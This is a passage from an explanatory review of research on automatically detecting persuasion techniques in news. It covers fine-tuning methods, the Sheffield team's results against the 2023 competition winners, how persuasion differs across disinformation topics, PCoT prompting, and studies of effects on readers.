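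A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix has 1,048,576 weights. At rank 8, A and B have 8 × 1,024 weights each, or 16,384 together, one sixty-fourth as many. The team used rank 8 for genre and framing, and rank 2, with 4,096 weights, for persuasion. After training, the developer can add the correction to W₀ and discard A and B, so the finished model runs as fast as the original. Adapters, by contrast, remain in the model as extra layers and slow it down slightly.

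The team trained each method on three sets of articles: the originals in all six languages, the same articles translated into English, and the English articles alone. The test articles were always in their original languages, so the experiment does not settle whether Sheffield's 2023 choice was right.

These are the average scores over the nine test languages, with macro F1 for genre and micro F1 for the other two tasks:

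| Task | Training articles | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | Six languages | 0.599 | 0.579 | 0.580 |
| Genre | English and translations | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.581 |
| Genre | English only | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.531 |
| Framing | Six languages | 0.567 | 0.534 | 0.548 |
| Framing | English and translations | 0.532 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| Framing | English only | 0.459 | 0.434 | 0.450 |
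| Persuasion | Six languages | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.422 |
| Persuasion | English and translations | 0.392 | 0.387 | 0.397 |
| Persuasion | English only | 0.271 | 0.264 | 0.236 |

Full fine-tuning was best for genre and framing, and LoRA was best for persuasion. LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from the six training languages, where LoRA averaged 0.469 and full fine-tuning 0.449. In the zero-shot languages, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead, with 0.357 against 0.349. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues suggest that LoRA may suit persuasion because the texts are shorter, the examples more numerous and the labels more uneven, but they did not test these explanations separately.

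The choice of training articles mattered much more than the method. Dropping the five other languages from training lowered the persuasion score by at least 0.12, whichever method the team used. Even the English score rose with the extra articles. With full fine-tuning, it was 0.340 after training on English alone, 0.349 after adding the other languages' articles untranslated, and 0.422 after adding them in translation. In 2023 the team had trained its English persuasion model without those translations.

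LoRA trained between 140 and 280 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and took 32% to 44% less time. On the persuasion task, peak memory fell from about 20 to 13 gigabytes. The paper reports the same reduction in weights for adapters, but the reduction calculated from its figures is roughly 20 to 80 times.

On framing, a single fully fine-tuned model from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues averaged 0.567, close to the 0.570 of their 2023 ensembles. Their best genre average was 0.599, well below the 2023 ensemble's score of about 0.71, although they describe both sets of results as mostly comparable to their 2023 submissions.

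### The gain over the 2023 winners

The team reports beating the best official score for detecting persuasion techniques in eight of the nine languages, by as much as 20% in English. The exception was Georgian, where KInIT's score remained the highest.

| Language | Best official score, 2023 | LoRA trained on six languages, average of three runs | Best later score reported by the team |
|---|---|---|---|
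| English | 0.376 | 0.377 | 0.449 |
| French | 0.469 | 0.486 | 0.492 |
| German | 0.513 | 0.523 | 0.542 |
| Italian | 0.550 | 0.587 | 0.599 |
| Polish | 0.430 | 0.421 | 0.450 |
| Russian | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| Spanish | 0.381 | 0.390 | 0.407 |
| Greek | 0.267 | 0.255 | 0.277 |
| Georgian | 0.457 | 0.404 | 0.448 |

The scores in the last column come from different methods and training sets, and they are all higher than the corresponding averages, so they appear to be the best individual runs. The team picked them knowing the test scores, whereas the 2023 competitors had to commit to one submission without feedback. (The paper attributes the English score to training on English alone, but those models averaged only about 0.34. It must come from the models that also trained on translations.)

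A fairer comparison uses one method for every language. LoRA trained on all six training languages beat the official best score in six of the nine languages tested, though in English by only 0.001. This is still a strong result, because the official best scores came from four different teams, and the LoRA model was trained without the development articles that KInIT had added for its final submission.

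Most of Sheffield's improvement since 2023 came from adopting methods KInIT had already used: a large multilingual model, joint training and a lower threshold. With these methods and full fine-tuning, the team's nine-language average rose from 0.346 to 0.418, almost the same as KInIT's 0.420. LoRA added another 0.011.

### Large language models on the same techniques

Since then, researchers have tried general-purpose language models that receive instructions instead of thousands of labelled examples. These studies used different texts and often a different list of techniques, so their scores can't be compared directly with Sheffield's.

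The closest successor to the 2023 task is a competition on parliamentary debates and social media, which Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) describe in *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task*. It added two techniques, appeal to pity and false equivalence, for a total of 25. The 2026 Slavic corpus uses the same list for Bulgarian and Polish debates and Russian posts on Telegram.

Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on an easier task than Sheffield's classifier had. The models only had to identify which of the six broad groups of techniques appeared in a sentence. Their micro F1 ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. They were best at detecting attacks on reputation and manipulative wording, and poor at detecting distraction, which includes whataboutism. Sheffield's classifier had much the same strengths and weaknesses.

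The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models of the RoBERTa family on all 25 techniques. Macro F1 was 0.24 in Bulgarian and 0.23 in Polish, close to the 0.24 to 0.29 the language models scored on just six groups. In Russian, which had far fewer labelled sentences, it was only 0.07, compared with at least 0.20 for the language models. Fine-tuning seems worthwhile when a language has a few thousand labelled sentences, and prompting seems to work better with fewer.

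Earlier language models had done badly even on easy techniques. In *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025), GPT-3.5 scored between 0.13 and 0.25 on name calling, depending on the prompt style, and fine-tuning it did not help. *Fine-grained Narrative Classification in Biased News Articles* (2025) proposes a workaround in which the model chooses a broad category, then a technique within it.

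All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores give little evidence of what the strongest current models can do. Researchers could compare them directly on the 2023 test, since Piskorski and colleagues left its submission system open after the competition to track later progress.

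## What the classifier found in disinformation

After retraining its classifier, the Sheffield team turned to disinformation, which is false or misleading content spread to deceive. Most earlier research on persuasion in disinformation had looked at a single topic, such as COVID-19. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared four: Islam, COVID-19, climate change and the Russo-Ukrainian war. The team used a RoBERTa-large model, trained on the competition articles in English translation, to label each sentence for 16 techniques.

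The collections differ greatly in size, with 10,240 sentences on the war and only 254 on climate change. They also mix social media posts, short claims and news articles.

### EUvsDisinfo

The war sentences come from a dataset that the team built and described in Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), *EUvsDisinfo*. The dataset is named after an EU project whose experts have published rebuttals of pro-Kremlin disinformation since 2015. Each rebuttal links to articles that spread a false story and to sources that contradict it. The team labelled an article as disinformation if the experts were rebutting it, and as trustworthy if they cited it as evidence. The team checked 350 links cited as evidence in 30 rebuttals and found none that led directly to disinformation.

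The team collected 35,839 pages and removed those that did not come from news outlets, along with error messages, paywalls, very short texts and links to other fact-checks. That left 18,249 articles in 42 languages, published between January 2015 and August 2023. Of these, 10,682 are disinformation and 7,567 are trustworthy. Sputnik and RT published over a quarter of the disinformation, while Reuters and the BBC were the largest sources of trustworthy articles.

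The average article has 6,346 characters, or roughly 40 sentences, so the 10,240 war sentences are equivalent to about 250 articles. Leite and colleagues do not explain how they selected the sentences.

### How the topics differ

The study compares topics using odds ratios. The odds of a technique appearing are the probability that it appears divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means the technique is equally common in both groups.

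Loaded language makes up 11% of the technique labels in the climate texts and about 24% in the other topics, so it is a little under half as common in the climate texts. The 24% is calculated from the reported odds ratio of 0.39. The odds of loaded language are 0.11 / 0.89 = 0.124 in the climate texts, so they must be 0.124 / 0.39 = 0.317 in the other topics, which is a share of 0.317 / 1.317. The odds ratio might suggest a larger gap because it is lower than the ratio of the two shares.

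The most striking ratios, in the opposite direction, are 11.37 for appeal to authority in climate texts, 19.28 for appeal to hypocrisy in war texts and 10.15 for repetition in texts on Islam. A technique can have a ratio this large and still be uncommon, because the ratio also depends on how rare the technique is elsewhere. The last two columns show what each ratio would imply under two assumed shares.

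| Topic and technique | Odds ratio | Share in this topic if 0.2% elsewhere | Share in this topic if 2% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, appeal to authority | 11.37 | 2.2% | 19% |
| War, appeal to hypocrisy | 19.28 | 3.7% | 28% |
| Islam, repetition | 10.15 | 2.0% | 17% |

The war result is easy to believe. Appeal to hypocrisy includes the reply that Western governments have invaded countries too. A pro-Kremlin outlet would naturally make that reply when writing about an invasion, and it has no obvious equivalent in a text about vaccines.

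### Other explanations for the differences

Some of the differences may come from how the percentages are calculated rather than from how people write disinformation on each topic. Each percentage is a share of all technique labels, so when one technique becomes more common, the shares of the others fall. If a collection has 100 labels, 24 of them loaded language, adding 118 appeals to authority lowers the share of loaded language from 24% to 11%, even though the writers use the same amount of it. The low ratio for loaded language in climate texts could partly be a side effect of the high ratio for appeal to authority.

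The type of text matters too. A short claim leaves less room for insults than an article, and a post may repeat a slogan or hashtag where an article would not. Because each topic has its own collection, the study can't fully separate the effects of topic and format. Comparing texts of the same format across topics would help separate them.

Classifier errors are probably the most serious problem, because they may be more frequent in some topics than others, depending on the vocabulary. Suppose nobody uses appeal to authority, but the classifier wrongly labels 10% of sentences that mention a scientist as using it. If half of the climate sentences mention a scientist and only 5% of the others do, the classifier will apply the label to 5% of climate sentences and 0.5% of the rest. Errors alone would then produce an odds ratio of about 10.5, close to the one reported.

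It is hard to say how often this classifier makes such mistakes. Leite and colleagues cite *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning* as its source, but the main experiments in that paper used a different model, XLM-RoBERTa-large. (One sentence there calls the model RoBERTa-large, so the difference may only be loose naming in the two papers.) The closest published figure is a micro F1 of 0.422 on English, for a fully fine-tuned model that was also trained on translations. That score covers all 23 techniques together, so it doesn't show how well the model detects appeal to authority.

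The classifier was also trained on paragraphs but applied to single sentences, which give it less context. This particularly affects repetition, which the classifier can detect only within a sentence. The high ratio for texts on Islam may therefore reflect repeated words more than repeated messages.

The small size of the climate collection also adds uncertainty, but not enough to overturn the result for loaded language. If the 254 sentences carry about one label each, about 28 of the labels are loaded language. The margin of error around 11% is then about four percentage points either way, so even the upper end is well below 24%. The sample is less adequate for the study's closer comparison of the categories of words used in the climate texts. If 254 labels were spread evenly over 16 techniques, each would have about 16, so a single source with a distinctive style could change the results.

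### Comparison with credible news

Leite and colleagues analysed only disinformation, so their study can't show whether honest news uses fewer persuasion techniques, or different ones. Honest climate reporting also quotes scientists, for example. Researchers could use the 7,567 trustworthy articles in EUvsDisinfo to make the comparison, but they would need to compare articles in the same language, because the share of disinformation varies widely between languages. In the part of the dataset that the team used to train detection models, 92% of the Russian articles are disinformation, compared with 6% of the English ones.

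In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, another group, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), used Sheffield's public classifiers on GATE Cloud to compare 12,427 articles from five propaganda outlets with 2,371 from established newspapers. They had selected the articles by keywords related to the war in Ukraine. The propaganda articles contained more persuasion techniques on average, especially loaded language, repetition, exaggeration or minimisation, and appeals to fear or prejudice. The genre classifier labelled more than three quarters of the propaganda articles as opinion, and the share it labelled as reporting was over six times higher in the newspapers.

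The direction of these results is plausible, but the size of the differences is less certain. Faye and colleagues counted techniques per article, and longer articles have more room for them. The propaganda was in nine languages and the newspapers in two, so variation in the classifier's accuracy between languages could also contribute to the differences. The genre labels have problems too. The classifier found more satire in the propaganda than in the newspapers, whereas human annotators in related work found satire in under 5% of articles, even propagandist ones. Faye and colleagues suggest that the propaganda resembles satire in style without being funny.

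Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between disinformation and credible texts in *PCoT*, where they used five language models to look for the six broad groups of techniques in news articles and social media posts. On average, the models flagged at least one group in 92% of the disinformation and 72% of the credible texts. Attacks on reputation, simplification, distraction and manipulative wording were more common in disinformation. Calls were about equally common in both, as was justification, the group that includes appeal to authority. This is another reason for caution about the high ratio in climate texts, since appeals to authority may be just as common in accurate writing about the climate.

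The gap between 92% and 72% is also too small for the presence of a technique to be much evidence of disinformation. In a collection where a third of the texts are disinformation, finding at least one technique in a text would raise the probability that it is disinformation from 33% to 39%, and finding none would lower it to about 12%.

### Using the labels to detect disinformation

A single technique label is weak evidence, so researchers usually treat technique labels as one of several credibility signals, which are features of a text that help someone judge how far to trust it. Srba and colleagues (2024) surveyed the automatic detection of these signals. The mix of techniques can be more informative than their presence. Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used the distribution of techniques to distinguish between propaganda, conspiracy theories and hyperpartisan news.

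One reason to use such signals is that models trained only on the text can learn to recognise the publisher instead of the deception. Faye and colleagues cite a RoBERTa model that separated their English propaganda from newspaper articles with 99.7% accuracy, which they found suspiciously high. The Sheffield team's own detection experiments on EUvsDisinfo have a related weakness. mBERT reached an average macro F1 of 0.83 over 14 languages, but the team balanced its training and test sets by language and label, not by publisher, so a model could learn Sputnik's style from the training articles and recognise it in the test articles.

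Faye and colleagues tried to make detection more robust by giving a small model genre, topic and technique labels along with a numerical summary of the words. They tested it on new sources, among other conditions, and report large average gains over a version without the labels. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because the model with labels was never more accurate than a program that always answered "propaganda". The scores imply that about 79.45% of the test articles were propaganda, so such a program would reach that accuracy. The version without labels scored either 79.45% or 20.54%, as it would if it gave the same answer for every article, and the large gains come from the two tests where it scored 20.54%.

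*PCoT* (Persuasion-Augmented Chain of Thought) offers better evidence that attention to persuasion helps detect disinformation. It uses no trained classifier. A language model first receives definitions of the six groups and their techniques, decides whether each group is present in the text, and explains why. In a second step, it receives the text again with this analysis and decides whether the text is disinformation.

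Modzelewski and colleagues tested the method on English texts from five datasets. One contains about 400 articles from the EUvsDisinfo project's database, all from 2024 or later, so that the models could not have seen them in training. These are the average F1 scores over the five language models:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 0.711 |
| Persuasion analysis and verdict in one step | 0.765 |
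| Two steps, with only a general definition of persuasion | 0.791 |
| Two steps, with the full list of techniques (PCoT) | 0.815 |

The third row is the average of the paper's scores for the individual models. It suggests that about three quarters of the gain comes from prompting the model to analyse persuasion at all, and the rest from the detailed list. Some of the gain may come simply from the extra step. With Llama 3.3 70B, a general method in which the model checks its own answer scored 0.835, almost the same as PCoT's 0.843, although it did much worse with some other models.

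The gain was larger for articles, where the average rose from 0.715 to 0.842, than for posts, where it rose from 0.700 to 0.758. PCoT helped least where the models had found no technique. Its average F1 on those texts was only 0.392, against 0.368 for ordinary prompts, partly because such texts are seldom disinformation, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. But a calmly worded falsehood also lacks the persuasion techniques this method relies on, so somebody still has to check the facts. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) found that persuasive wording makes claims harder for automated fact-checkers to judge.

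### Effects on readers

None of these studies measures whether the techniques persuade anyone. A classifier can count appeals to authority in a text, but measuring their effect on readers takes an experiment. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one with 5,121 participants in Germany, France, Ireland, Italy and Poland. Nohlen and Bruns (2025) summarise it in *Some persuasion techniques make misinformation more persuasive but backfire for true information*. Participants read true and false claims about climate change, with or without one of seven techniques, and rated how much they agreed with each claim and how persuasive they found it.

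The seven techniques on average had no significant effect on agreement with false claims, and they lowered agreement with true ones. Two techniques, appeal to authority and black-and-white reasoning (which corresponds to the false dilemma), did raise agreement with false claims, but loaded language did not.

Appeal to authority was unusually common and loaded language unusually rare in the climate disinformation the Sheffield team studied, perhaps because people who spread it have learned what works. The two studies can't establish that, because neither looked at why writers choose a technique. The experiment also used standard wordings, such as "Renowned climate scientists are confident in their assessment that", and real texts vary far more. Most of its participants already accepted climate science, with 82% believing that human activity causes climate change, so the effects might differ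 among people who doubt it.

Labels can also teach readers to notice the techniques. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda*, trained people with annotated examples and found that they became better at recognising propaganda and persuasion techniques, though the results varied by technique. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the annotations to experts or to AI. This is encouraging for automatic labelling, but it also means readers may trust a classifier's mistakes as readily as an expert's judgement.
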